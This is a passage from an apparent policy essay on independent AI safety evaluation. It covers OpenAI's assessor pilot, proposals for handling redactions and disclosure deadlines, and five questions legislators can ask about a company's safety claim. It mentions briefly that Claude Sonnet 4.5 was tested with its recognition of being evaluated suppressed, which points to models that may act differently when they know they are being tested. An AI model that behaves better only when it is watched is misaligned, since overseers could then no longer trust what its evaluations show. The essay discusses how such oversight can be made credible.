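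The programme is a credible signal because the assessors have the right to describe their limits. OpenAI can keep a piece of evidence out of a report, but Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when that has weakened their conclusions. A company that wanted only a favourable certificate would have been unwise to agree to this, and the dispute with Apollo has already embarrassed OpenAI. So the pilot is modest evidence that OpenAI wants more than reassurance. OpenAI may still prefer this arrangement to a law, though, because a law could give evaluators access that OpenAI couldn't narrow.

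In a Financial Express opinion article, a start-up investor suggests a sensible division of control. Companies could correct factual errors and identify details that would be dangerous to publish, and an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. The public version of the evaluation would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal for security flaws, as long as the company can't extend the deadline indefinitely.

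### Five questions to ask about a safety claim

A legislator judging a company's safety claim, such as Anthropic's claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5, can answer some easier questions before considering the company's motive.

1. What exactly does the company claim? Anthropic said that the model did no worse than its predecessors in certain tests, even with its recognition of them suppressed. It did not claim to have shown that the model was safe everywhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about other settings.
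2. Who can check it? Only people with access to Claude's internals can, so until somebody independent repeats the test, the claim depends partly on Anthropic's word.
3. What does the company withhold? Outsiders have neither the model's weights nor a list of every experiment, so they don't know whether Anthropic's researchers tried other changes that made the model behave worse.
4. Which rule does somebody cite it against? Nobody is known to have used this result to oppose a bill. If a lobbyist did, the legislator should ask whether the rule needs the tool at all. A duty to report incidents, for instance, doesn't.
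5. What would the company do if the tool failed? It might delay the release, rely on other tests or carry on as before. Anthropic has published no rule for this case, so the legislator has to predict its decision from its motives and past conduct. She could instead write the consequence into the law.
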